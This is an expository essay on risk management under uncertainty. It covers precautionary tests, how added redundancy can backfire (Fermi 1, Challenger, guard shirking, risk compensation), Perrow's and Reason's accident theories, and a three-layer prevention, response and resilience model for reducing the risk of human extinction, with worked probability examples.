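1. Is an opposite effect, at least as important, equally credible?
2. Could something just as bad happen as easily without the action?
3. Is the action new and untried?
4. Could its effects spread without limit in space or time?
5. Does it interfere with a complex system, such as an ecosystem, that people may be unable to restore?

Suppose a company wants to release an engineered grass that needs little water and crowds out wild grasses. Biologists have examined every specific worry, such as soil erosion and harm to grazing animals, and found nothing wrong, but the grass might still do harm in a way nobody has thought of. Keeping the wild grasses might also lead to an unforeseen disaster, but that is less credible because they have grown there for thousands of years. The engineered grass is new, its seeds could spread across a continent,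 and nobody could be sure of restoring the old grassland, so the possibility of unforeseen harm justifies precautions. Making the grass sterile and trying it first on an island would limit how far its effects spread and how long they last.

Suppose someone objects to a new bus timetable because it might start a quarrel that grows into a war. The objection fails on the first two questions because the new timetable might equally well prevent a war, and keeping the old one could just as easily lead to one. The other three questions raise no concern, since towns often change their timetables, the direct effects are local, and the council can reverse the change.

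A possibility can pass these tests and still turn out to be imaginary. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater, a reported new form of water, might spread at the expense of ordinary water and destroy life on Earth. The supposed danger was new, had no obvious limits and threatened every ecosystem. Scientists soon found that polywater did not exist, which they might never have learned if they had stopped all experiments. The tests therefore show which possibilities deserve attention, but a ban on research may be the wrong response. Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, puts a scientific evaluation before the tests and ends by looking for a course of action that people could still defend in retrospect.

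### Judgements of likelihood return

Whoever chooses the scenarios can also change which option the rules select. If the table included an earthquake that destroyed the plant regardless of its barriers, the loss would be 200 million plus the price of any barriers, or 200, 210 and 230 million for the three options. Maximin would then select no barriers, because they only add to the loss in the worst case.

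The owner can reasonably leave out the earthquake without estimating its probability, because barriers make no difference to it. Minimax regret excludes it automatically and still results in one barrier. But the owner will also want to leave out some accidents that barriers could affect, because they are too far-fetched. Gardiner applies maximin only to "realistic" outcomes, and Sunstein points out that calling an outcome unrealistic is already a judgement about its probability. Ben-Haim likewise accepts that identifying a meaningful worst case takes knowledge and judgement, and that planning for everything the laws of science allow would be uselessly cautious.

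These rules require some sense of what is likely, but not exact probabilities. Hansson first asks only whether one possibility is more credible than its opposite, and if nobody can tell which is, he treats them as equally credible. This question is often easier to answer than whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a million.

The economist Milton Friedman took the Bayesian view that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that one could also infer such probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, but that this wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds.

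An owner can still work out which probabilities would justify a choice. Three barriers give a lower expected loss than one only if the probability of a large leak is at least about 40 per cent. An owner who is confident that it is below 5 per cent can therefore rule out three barriers on expected loss without knowing the exact probability. Whether to build the first barrier also depends on how likely a small leak is. However, the owner's confidence may rest on a mistaken analysis, which matters most if a large leak would cause a catastrophe that isn't reflected in the table's figures.

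## How added protection can make a system less safe

The plant owner's table includes the cost of extra barriers but not the accidents they sometimes cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear sites were under pressure to hire more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. He argued that extra protection can backfire in three ways: the added parts can introduce faults that disable everything at once, people can leave the work to others, and operators can take larger risks because they feel protected.

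### A safety plate that melted the fuel

Fermi 1 was a reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. Near the end of construction, engineers screwed zirconium plates to a steel cone below the core. If the sodium stopped flowing and the core melted, the plates were supposed to spread out the molten fuel so that it could cool. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) recounts that two of the plates came loose and the sodium pushed one against the bottom of the core. On 5 October 1966 the operators raised the reactor to half power, its highest level so far, and parts of two fuel assemblies melted. Later calculations and experiments indicated that the plate had blocked about 97 per cent of the coolant flow to those assemblies.

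Engineers eventually concluded that the complete loss of flow they had feared was impossible, so they did not put the plates back. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* argues that the designers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a plate broke off. It compares Fermi with the *Eastland*, a passenger steamer that rolled over at its dock in Chicago in 1915, killing more than 800 people. The *Eastland*'s owners had added lifeboats and rafts after the *Titanic* disaster, and the weight made an already top-heavy ship less stable. So lifeboats are not always the cheap and harmless precaution on which Hansson's argument depends.

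Spare parts can cause trouble similar to that caused by the zirconium plates, because something has to detect a failure and bring in the spare. When an airliner's engine fails, an electronic supervisor cuts off its fuel, adjusts the rudder and compensates for the lost thrust. Downer points out that the supervisor has to be as reliable as the most critical system it manages. Engineers cannot make the supervisor that reliable by duplicating it, since the duplicates would need a supervisor of their own. Downer also cites Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system had nearly triggered nuclear war.

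### Why the fourth component does harm

A simple model shows how a designer might decide when to stop. Suppose a system works as long as one of its components does, and each component fails independently with probability 0.05. Each also brings a 0.002 chance of disabling the whole system, for example by catching fire. With *n* components,

P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.05ⁿ)(1 − 0.002)ⁿ

| Components | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that at least one disables the system | Total |
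|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0040 | 0.0065 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0060 | 0.0061 |
| 4 | less than 0.00001 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |

The second component cuts the total probability of failure by a factor of eight. The third component barely lowers it, and the fourth raises it by almost a third, because hardly any risk of separate failures is left to remove. Each further component adds roughly 0.002 to the probability.

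The designer does not need to know the 0.002 chance that each component disables the system very precisely, because three components remain the best choice if it is anywhere between about 1 in 8,400 and 1 in 420. The assumption that components fail independently matters more. If they share a tenth of their ordinary failures, as in the beta-factor model, the total chance of system failure is about 0.011 with either two or three components, so the third is a waste of money.

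Downer gives a similar example with imaginary, very unreliable engines. Each fails on one flight in ten, one failure in ten destroys the aircraft, and any one working engine can keep it in the air. A plane with two such engines is lost on 2.8 per cent of flights, and a plane with four on 3.9 per cent. Boeing used the same reasoning, with realistic figures, when it argued that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more. Airlines have run jet engines for so many hours that Boeing could estimate how often an engine would destroy the aircraft. Sagan says it is often hard to know when to stop adding safety devices to more complex systems, because nobody can predict the probabilities of extremely rare events.

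### When people rely on each other

People may do less when they know that somebody else is also responsible, which Sagan calls social shirking. A spare pump, by contrast, does not pump less because another pump is running.

In hospitals, two nurses often have to check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* explains that some of these checks are independent, while in others one nurse merely confirms what the other has found. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. Double-checking therefore reduced errors, but the second nurse prevented fewer than three in ten of those that one nurse would have let through. Shirking may be part of the reason, and the oncology survey mentions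 that double-checking spreads responsibility. But the figures don't show how much is due to shirking and how much to mistakes that are hard for anyone to spot, the problem that Eckhardt and Lee described in software.

Two people do worse than one only if each becomes much more careless. Suppose a person working alone misses one danger in 100. Two people whose mistakes are independent do worse only if each misses more than one in ten, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If a person working alone misses one danger in four, two people do worse if each misses more than half. Adding a second person is therefore more likely to backfire through shirking when people were unreliable to begin with.

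In Sagan's model of a guard force, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are 84 per cent effective, but adding more reduces the total, and six have no effect. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed one assumption. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, rather than by 15 percentage points, the force reaches about 92 per cent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the loss is only 5 per cent, the force's effectiveness rises to almost 100 per cent and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

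No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn also suggested reasons guards might become more effective in larger numbers. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. Hiring more guards makes it more likely that one of them works for the attackers, which is Sagan's example of a new common failure. But a single traitor would be a disaster among five guards facing three attackers, and probably not among twenty.

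In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated managers who keep hiring guards until security seems adequate. When the managers could not vet and supervise the new guards properly, infiltrators got in and security fell. Shirking wasted money but did not cause such a fall by itself. That result depends partly on Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that a guard never becomes less than 55 per cent effective, so enough hiring can always make up for shirking. In Sagan's model, effectiveness can fall to zero. The managers did much better when they expanded supervision along with the guard force.

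### The second O-ring

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The joint had two rubber O-rings, and the second was supposed to seal it if the first leaked. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned the night before the launch that the unusual cold might stop the first ring from sealing in time.

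Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a delay. According to Sagan, they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the secondary O-ring. One later said they had asked what would happen if the engineers were right, and "the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat". But the cold had made both rings less resilient.

Sagan calls this overcompensation, meaning that the managers accepted a more dangerous launch because they trusted the backup. The official inquiry instead stressed pressure to launch on time, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's rules and culture had made risky flights seem normal. All three accounts may be partly true, and nobody can know what the managers would have decided with only one ring in the joint. Still, the manager's statement is unusually direct evidence that a backup helped change a decision.

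Researchers have long disputed whether people generally behave this way. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety standards had brought no overall benefit because drivers in safer cars took more risks. *Give PrEP a chance* reports that later work showed his results were wrong. The weaker claim is that people offset some of the safety they gain by taking more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. For example, a device that halves the danger of each hour on the road backfires only if people then do more than twice as much dangerous driving.

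Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Using phone location data, they found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after mask orders. If people had previously been out for four hours a day, 24 more minutes would add a tenth to their exposure, so a mask that cut the risk per minute by more than about 9 per cent would still leave them better off. The real balance is less clear, because some of the extra visits were to restaurants, where the risk is high.

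*Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. People kept less distance from someone in a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but in five of six field experiments they kept at least as much distance when masks were worn. One laboratory experiment suggested that people were stepping back from those without masks rather than moving closer to those with them. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* did find compensation, but described it as partial at best.

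The evidence on bicycle helmets is also mixed. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had some volunteers wear a helmet and others a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye-tracking device. The helmet wearers took more risks in a laboratory test, although the helmet could not protect them from those risks. However, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a meta-analysis in which helmets reduced cyclists' injuries, with little evidence of harmful side effects.

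Risk compensation seems real in some settings but usually too small to cancel the protection. However, most of the evidence is about individuals facing familiar dangers, and a manager with a launch schedule to keep has more to gain from trusting a backup than a shopper does from trusting a mask.

### Accidents that nobody designed against

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic theory after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not intend and the operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, with one event following another so quickly that people have little time to understand the problem and intervene. Sooner or later, several small failures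 will combine in a way nobody planned for.

Downer describes a mild incident of this kind. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upwards. One of its accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, had failed. It had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a broken accelerometer would send no voltage. This one sent a high voltage, which the computer misinterpreted. The crew turned back and landed.

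On Perrow's view, another safety device may therefore make a system less safe by adding parts and connections. He thought that the space shuttle had so much redundancy that even its designers could not fully predict its behaviour. But his theory does not predict how often such accidents will happen. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled too, yet they rarely crash, so "normal" accidents need not be frequent, at least where people have had a long time to learn.

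### Holes that stay open

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) looked for causes that were present long before an accident. An active failure, such as a pilot's mistake, does harm at once. A latent failure, such as poor training or a badly maintained valve, can lie unnoticed for years until something else goes wrong. Reason cites a study of 180 events at nuclear plants in which people created at least 92 per cent of the root causes. Operators introduced only about 8 per cent, and most of the rest came from maintenance and management.

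Reason later pictured each barrier as a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes for its weaknesses. A hazard gets through only when holes in all the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random. If they did so independently, multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities would give the probability that a hazard gets through all of them. But Reason's 1990 paper traces many latent failures back to senior managers, and a single budget cut can weaken several barriers.

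In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argues that gaps in a system's defences also tend to persist, because breaking one of several defences has no visible effect. Someone who skips an inspection saves time immediately and sees nothing go wrong. If everyone is under pressure to cut costs, the defences decay together until an ordinary mistake is enough to cause a disaster.

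One of Rasmussen's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. Extra equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. The company had also moved it to a route with an unsuitable berth, and the crew were under pressure to leave on time. People in different departments had made these decisions separately, and none could see how little protection was left.

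Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, calls this the "fallacy" of defence in depth, unless managers take special precautions. He recommends finding hidden faults sooner and thinks that this will usually achieve more than making them rarer. If a standby barrier develops λ hidden faults a year, and engineers test it every T years and repair what they find, then for small values of λT

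share of time the barrier is broken ≈ λT/2

A standby pump that develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average is broken about 5 per cent of the time if it is tested yearly, and about 0.4 per cent if it is tested monthly. If nobody ever tests it, the chance that it has failed is 63 per cent after ten years and 95 per cent after thirty. Two such pumps with independent faults would be broken at the same time about 144 times less often with monthly tests than with yearly ones.

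In the formula, making faults twelve times rarer would help as much as testing twelve times as often. Rasmussen's advice makes practical sense because a monthly test is usually easier to arrange than a pump that develops faults one-twelfth as often.

### Practice and inspection

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow expected. Serious accidents are uncommon on American aircraft carriers, for example, even though planes land on a short, crowded deck. Downer notes that Rochlin and colleagues considered redundancy a key reason for such success. Members of a naval navigation team share knowledge and have a light enough workload to check each other's work. In these teams, sharing responsibility for a task seems to make people more careful instead of less.

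This is good evidence that shirking and hidden decay are avoidable. But carrier crews launch and land aircraft constantly, so they see mistakes quickly. The same habits may be much harder to maintain among people who guard against something that never happens.

Tests can provide some of the missing practice. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, American nuclear plants used to face a mock attack about once every eight years, but after 2001 they faced one about every three. Bunn thinks these exercises have been extremely valuable for finding weaknesses and could also show how the number of guards affects performance. They are not fully realistic, because the guards know when the attack is coming and may try harder that day.

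Testing also carries risks. The Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of the plant's electrical supply, and the test plan required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling.

### If the hazard has never occurred

Shirking gets worse when a barrier is never needed. Guards who have never faced an attack cannot tell whether their colleagues would do their part, and neither can their managers. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists low perceived risk among the reasons nurses skip checks, and a risk that has never materialised tends to seem very low. The hidden decay that Rasmussen describes also gets worse, because no emergency exposes the faults.

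New common failures can show up without the hazard, as when the loose plate at Fermi caused unusually high temperatures months before the fuel melted. They do not necessarily become more frequent, but they become harder to justify. A barrier that always prevents a once-in-10,000-years disaster still does more harm than good if it causes an equally bad one once in 5,000 years. Nobody can make this comparison without knowing how likely the hazard is, so it is safer to choose barriers that cannot cause anything as bad as what they are meant to prevent.

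People who have never worried about a hazard may not change their behaviour when a barrier is added, because they have no fear for it to relieve. The greater danger of overcompensation comes from people who know about the hazard and approve a risky activity because a safeguard exists. A driver who trusts the brakes too much will probably have a few frightening moments before a crash, but someone who trusts a barrier that has never been used gets no such warning and may take a long period without accidents as proof that it works.

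## Prevention, response and resilience against human extinction

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can learn from past cases which barriers would stop it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues start instead from disasters that never came close to causing it. They note that harmful events with some new feature happen all the time but hardly any could have killed everyone, and they credit three layers of defence for this.

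Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. People tend to avoid or discourage whatever harms them, so a process can hurt large numbers only if it needs little human help or gets around this resistance. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global. Once people notice great damage, they may work together to contain it, unless the process hampers their cooperation or already has too much momentum. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. People live all over the planet, and some are out of contact for months or have several years' food stored. A few survivors might be able to rebuild.

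Prevention, response and resilience resemble the five levels of nuclear safety in that each layer matters only when the one before it has failed. But nobody designed these three layers. They already exist to some extent, and governments can strengthen them. A measure belongs to the layer where it blocks the harm, regardless of when people take it, so an epidemic plan written years in advance still counts as response. Some measures help at more than one layer.

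### How a risk gets past each layer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify every risk by its origin, its scaling and its endgame. Natural risks, such as asteroid impacts, start without human involvement. They distinguish the other origins by how many people it takes to cause the harm, and by what those people know and want.

| | Harm not foreseen | Harm foreseen but not intended | Harm intended |
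|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Unseen risk: a new technology with unknown dangers | Accident risk: a nuclear war started by a faulty system | Malicious risk: extreme terrorism |
| Many people | Latent risk: burning fossil fuels before anyone understood the effect on the climate | Commons risk: countries failing to act together on global warming | Conflict risk: war |

The border between few and many lies somewhere around 100,000 to a million people, but most plausible risks need far fewer or far more.

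Scaling describes how the damage becomes global. With a large risk, the damage is already global when people can first react. A leverage risk grows in a few big steps, often through systems built to concentrate power or control. A cascading risk grows in many moderate steps, as an epidemic does, which usually leaves more chances to intervene.

The endgame is how the catastrophe reaches the last survivors. A ubiquity risk is present everywhere people could live, a vector risk travels with people, and an agency risk comes from someone who tries to reach everybody. The other two classes work indirectly. A habitat risk ruins the environment that people depend on, and a capability risk destroys an ability that society needs in the long run, such as the ability to recover from collapse.

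An asteroid that causes an "impact winter" is a natural risk, a large risk and a habitat risk. Astronomers can try to find it early enough for engineers to deflect it. If it hits, the damage is large from the start, so only preparations made beforehand can limit it. The survivors then have to live through years when dust in the air prevents them from growing food.

Now suppose that an early-warning system malfunctions and a nuclear power launches its missiles because it believes it is about to be destroyed. If a nuclear winter follows, this is an accident risk, a leverage risk and a habitat risk. Prevention requires failsafe equipment and careful routines. There are few opportunities to respond, but blocking even one step of the escalation could achieve a great deal. For resilience, the problem is the same as after the asteroid, and the same food supplies would help.

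A nuclear war can also belong to other classes. One that grows out of a conventional war is a conflict, leverage and capability risk if humanity survives it but never rebuilds, and later dies out from something an advanced society could easily have avoided. Storing food for a few dark years would not be enough to prevent extinction in this case. Classifying risks helps against hazards that cannot be quantified, because one measure can work against a whole class. For example, restricting access to dangerous information may stop many malicious groups, whatever they plan to attack.

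### Which factor can be halved most often?

The scheme gives the probability *p* that a particular risk causes human extinction within some period, such as by 2100, as

p = c × g × e

The first factor, *c*, is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. The second, *g*, is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has started. The last, *e*, is the probability that humanity dies out, given that the catastrophe has become global.

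Suppose that *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.01, so that *p* is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Lowering *c* by 0.1 halves *p* to 0.0005. Lowering *g* by 0.1 only reduces *p* to 0.0008, because 0.1 is a fifth of *g* but half of *c*. Halving *e* also reduces *p* to 0.0005, although *e* falls by only 0.005. A reduction of half a percentage point at the last layer therefore lowers *p* as much as a reduction of ten percentage points at the first.

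Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should compare relative changes and ask which factor they can halve the most times, but add that a factor close to 100 per cent may be very hard to halve. To halve its failure rate, a layer that stops only 2 threats in 100 would have to stop 51, whereas a layer that stops 98 would have to stop 99. A large asteroid that causes a catastrophe will almost certainly cause a global one, so *g* is close to 1, and the paper recommends spending on deflection and food security instead. A very low probability may also be hard to halve, since the remaining failures may mostly be ones nobody has thought of.

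The case for spreading money over all three layers depends on diminishing returns. In a hypothetical example, the first halving of *c* costs 1 million dollars, the first halving of *g* costs 3 million and the first halving of *e* costs 5 million. Each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the one before. With 3 million dollars, it is best to spend everything on prevention and halve *c* twice. With 15 million, spending only on prevention halves *c* four times and cuts *p* to a sixteenth. Halving *c* three times and *g* and *e* once each costs the same and cuts *p* to a thirty-second.

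Defence in depth is not always the best use of a budget. According to the paper's summary, splitting the money is usually best, but the paper argues only that this tends to be true if and only if the total is relatively large. It does not estimate how large. Returns also do not always diminish from the start. A mission that pushes an asteroid half as far as necessary may achieve nothing, and dividing a small budget among three defences could leave all of them unfinished.

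### The advice without the numbers

Halving any factor halves *p*, even if nobody knows what *p* is. This is useful because people disagree widely about how large the risks are. A 2022 forecasting tournament included experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-range questions. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly changed either group's views.

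Dividing the medians puts *e* at roughly 30 per cent for the experts and 11 per cent for the superforecasters. The two groups could still agree that halving *e* is better than cutting *c* by a tenth.

But they would have to estimate those relative changes, which is easy only for some hazards. If a survey finds half of the large asteroids that were still unknown, and engineers can deflect any that it finds, the risk from that group falls by half, whatever it was before. Nobody can count the dangers from technologies that have not been invented in a similar way, or say by what fraction better laboratory safety norms would reduce them. Rough ranges can be enough to choose between two measures, but only if they do not overlap. If extra food stores would cut *e* by at least a third, and a treaty would cut *c* by at most a tenth, the food stores are more effective.

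Relative changes in risk also cannot show how much to spend in total. In a world of 8 billion people, halving an extinction risk of one in a thousand prevents 4 million expected deaths, while halving a risk of one in a billion prevents four. Relative changes cannot show how to divide money between risks either, a question Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open.

Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, doubts that halving a risk is equally valuable whatever its initial size. If survival brings a fixed reward, cutting a risk from 0.5 to 0.25 is worth 50 times as much as cutting one from 0.01 to 0.005. But if these are yearly risks of extinction in two different worlds, and the cut is permanent, humanity's expected survival rises from 2 years to 4 in the more dangerous world and from 100 to 200 in the safer one. Halving the smaller risk is then worth more. Howes notes that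 this does not affect the choice between layers, because halving any of the three factors of a single risk leads to the same *p*.

### When prevention changes what is left

Howes describes the factors as independent, but because *g* and *e* are conditional, the multiplication rule applies even if the barriers are linked. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar product for AI, multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that it leads to a permanent disaster, and point out that this doesn't require independence.

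Planners do have to estimate each factor for the right cases. The relevant value of *g* is how often people would fail to contain an accident that had already got past prevention. Such accidents may be unusually hard to stop, so the failure rate for ordinary accidents could underestimate *g*.

Unlike the formula, the advice about halving assumes that the other factors stay the same. That assumption can be badly wrong when planners treat several hazards as one. With the probabilities from the worked example, a global catastrophe happens in 10,000 of 100,000 possible versions of this century, and 100 end in extinction. Suppose that 9,000 of the catastrophes come from a milder hazard, which causes 9 of the extinctions, and 1,000 come from a more severe one, which causes the other 91.

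| What prevention stops | Global catastrophes left | Extinctions left | Value of *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 100 | 1 per cent |
| Half of each kind | 5,000 | 50 | 1 per cent |
| 5,000 of the milder kind | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9 per cent |
| All 9,000 of the milder kind | 1,000 | 91 | 9.1 per cent |
| 500 of the severe kind | 9,500 | about 55 | 0.6 per cent |

Halving the number of global catastrophes halves the number of extinctions only if prevention works equally well against the milder and the more severe hazard. If the halving comes entirely from stopping milder catastrophes, extinctions fall by only 5 per cent, because the remaining catastrophes are deadlier on average. Eliminating the milder hazard lowers the risk of extinction by only 9 per cent. Stopping 500 severe catastrophes prevents almost half of the extinctions, although it hardly changes the total number of catastrophes.

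The tournament provides a less extreme example. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar published the superforecasters' median estimates for nuclear weapons and AI up to 2100. Nuclear weapons had a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 0.074 per cent chance of causing extinction, which included any fall below 5,000 people. For AI, the chances were 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. If we simply add the two hazards together, removing nuclear weapons would cut the risk of catastrophe by about 65 per cent but the risk of extinction by only 16 per cent. The forecasters stopped updating their estimates in October 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI, so the levels are out of date, but the example depends only on a large difference in how often each kind of catastrophe would end in extinction.

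Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if prevention mainly stops the catastrophes that people could recover from, humanity's overall risk goes down, but so does its chance of recovering from the catastrophes that remain. Someone who looked only at *e* might think that the policy had made things worse.

The obvious remedy is to calculate *p* for each hazard and then combine the results, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest for future work. Howes gives the formula for two hazards that are independent of each other:

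p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For small risks this is almost the same as adding them. But a single named hazard is often a mixture as well. "Nuclear war" covers both a few explosions and thousands, and a policy that prevents small wars may do little about large ones. Planners can separate the cases they know about, but not the cases within hazards that nobody has listed, so they have little reason to expect that halving *c* would halve *p* for those hazards.

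The other factors can also change because the layers affect each other. In the 2020 paper's example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might strengthen response by slowing the spread but weaken resilience by delaying research on a treatment that would stop the disease from being fatal. Sienicki and Sienicki add that prevention and recovery may use the same resources, such as monitoring systems and working institutions, so investing in these could lower two factors at once and losing them could raise both.

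### Conditions that weaken every layer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "underlying risk factors" for events and conditions that would never kill everyone themselves but make many other risks more dangerous. A regional war, for example, can make governments less willing to cooperate on anything else. Growing specialisation and dependence on global trade may make it harder for survivors to manage alone. These factors resemble the common causes of failure that engineers worry about, but they may only weaken the barriers, not break them.

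Because the factors multiply, small changes to each layer can have a large combined effect. If a breakdown in cooperation raised *c*, *g* and *e* by a quarter each, the extinction risk in the worked example would nearly double, from 0.001 to about 0.00195. A measure that lowered each factor by a fifth would cut the risk almost in half. It might do the same for many hazards at once, including some that nobody has identified, so such measures are attractive when planners cannot list the threats.

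A global catastrophe can be a risk factor, because a second one may strike before people have repaired their defences. The paper compares this with the deadliest accident in aviation, the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack on another airport had forced aircraft to divert to Tenerife. Separate routes for taxiing and take-off would have prevented the collision, but planes could no longer use them because of the resulting congestion.

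Better global governance looks like a promising remedy, but if closer coordination also makes countries more dependent on each other, a failure in one place may spread more easily. The paper leaves open whether an extra dollar does more good against a specific risk, a class of risks or an underlying factor. Answering that would require estimating how strongly each factor affects each layer, which is probably even harder than making estimates for a single hazard.

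### Should the earlier layers get more?

Prevention is useful whenever a threat arises, while resilience is useful only after a global catastrophe. Grilo argues in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* that prevention may therefore deserve the largest share of funding and resilience the smallest.

In Grilo's model, each life is worth more as fewer people remain. If the population falls to a thousandth of its former size, saving one person counts a thousand times as much. But the model also assumes that catastrophes become rarer with size, following a power law, and this rarity outweighs the extra value on both sets of estimates. If the cost per life is the same, saving lives in such a catastrophe has about 35 per cent of the expected value of saving them in normal times on the superforecasters' estimates, and about 56 per cent on the experts' estimates.

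In a comment on Grilo's post, Cotton-Barratt objected that this curve treats extinction as almost impossible from the start. The largest events may have a different cause from the smaller ones, such as a powerful new technology, and may then be more likely than the curve implies. Grilo answered that, at the highest death tolls, past wars become rarer even faster than a power law predicts. This is useful evidence about wars, but it doesn't help much in estimating the risk from technologies that did not exist at the time. As Cotton-Barratt pointed out, there are no data on catastrophes that kill a large fraction of humanity.

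If the only aim is to avoid extinction, a layer should not be favoured just because it is needed more often, since the formula already accounts for how often each layer is needed. In the worked example, resilience is needed in only one case in ten, but halving *e* reduces the risk of extinction as much as halving *c*.

But hardly anyone cares only about extinction. In the same example, halving *c* also cuts the chance of any catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, and the chance of a global one from 10 to 5 per cent. Of these two chances, halving *g* halves only the second, and halving *e* changes neither. If the three halvings cost the same, prevention is clearly the best choice. Cotton-Barratt agreed that society should put more weight on response, and especially on prevention, than the paper's analysis of extinction suggests.

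The superforecasters may have reasoned similarly. After the tournament, the organisers asked them how they would divide 50 billion dollars in a world that spent nothing yet on catastrophic risks. They gave the largest share to nuclear risk and the next largest to AI, although they considered extinction through AI about five times as likely. They may also have thought that nuclear risk was easier to reduce.

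The case for prevention is weaker for hazards that nobody has foreseen. For these, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can recommend only general measures, such as good safety norms, regular searches for new dangers, and organisations where warnings reach decision-makers. Response can begin once people notice the damage, even if they don't yet understand it. Resilience may require even less knowledge of the cause. The main exception is an agency risk from an opponent far more powerful than humanity, where Baum doubts that resilience would achieve much.

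## Population spread, refuges and reserve food as the last barrier

Jebari argues that the causes of failure in engineered systems could also lead to disasters that might end humanity. Governments might try to cool the climate using a poor theory of how it works, and ruin it. A nuclear war might coincide with unusually active volcanoes and do far more damage than anyone had calculated. Jebari relies on humanity's numbers, spread and variety as a safety factor against such surprises, and on underground refuges as a barrier. Both belong to the last of the three layers, resilience.

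### How many people are spare?

Humanity's nearest equivalent to a bridge's safety factor is the number of people alive divided by the number needed for the species to survive. Biologists call this second number the minimum viable population, the smallest isolated group with a high chance, commonly 90 per cent, of surviving for many generations. Baum cites estimates for humans from 150 to 40,000. With 8 billion people alive, the safety factor is at least 200,000, so a catastrophe could kill 99.9995 per cent of people and still leave 40,000.

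But that ratio describes redundancy more than a safety factor, because it counts spares and includes no load. In engineers' terms, humanity is a system that needs 40,000 of its 8 billion components, and if people died independently of each other, almost nothing could wipe it out. The risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on whether one cause can reach everyone. A large population helps against a hazard that misses a few people at random, and a wide spread helps against one that strikes only some regions, but neither helps against a poison that fills the whole atmosphere.

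The survivors would also have to find each other. If 40,000 people were spread evenly over the land outside Antarctica, there would be one person per 3,400 square kilometres or so. Jebari infers that population growth makes extinction less likely, which is true if nothing else changes. But air travel and global trade have also grown, giving a disease or a shortage more ways to reach everybody.

Jebari also counts diversity as part of the reserve. Farmers prefer animals that grow fast and have tender meat, so their herds become more alike, and one unknown germ could kill a large share of them. Human diversity may matter in the same way, but nobody can know which kind will matter. Planners who think only of pandemics might protect the diversity in people's immune systems and let some other useful kind disappear. Jebari therefore advises treating every kind of diversity as valuable unless there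 is a reason not to. This is hard to act on, because diversity often costs money and the advice gives no way to choose what to pay for.

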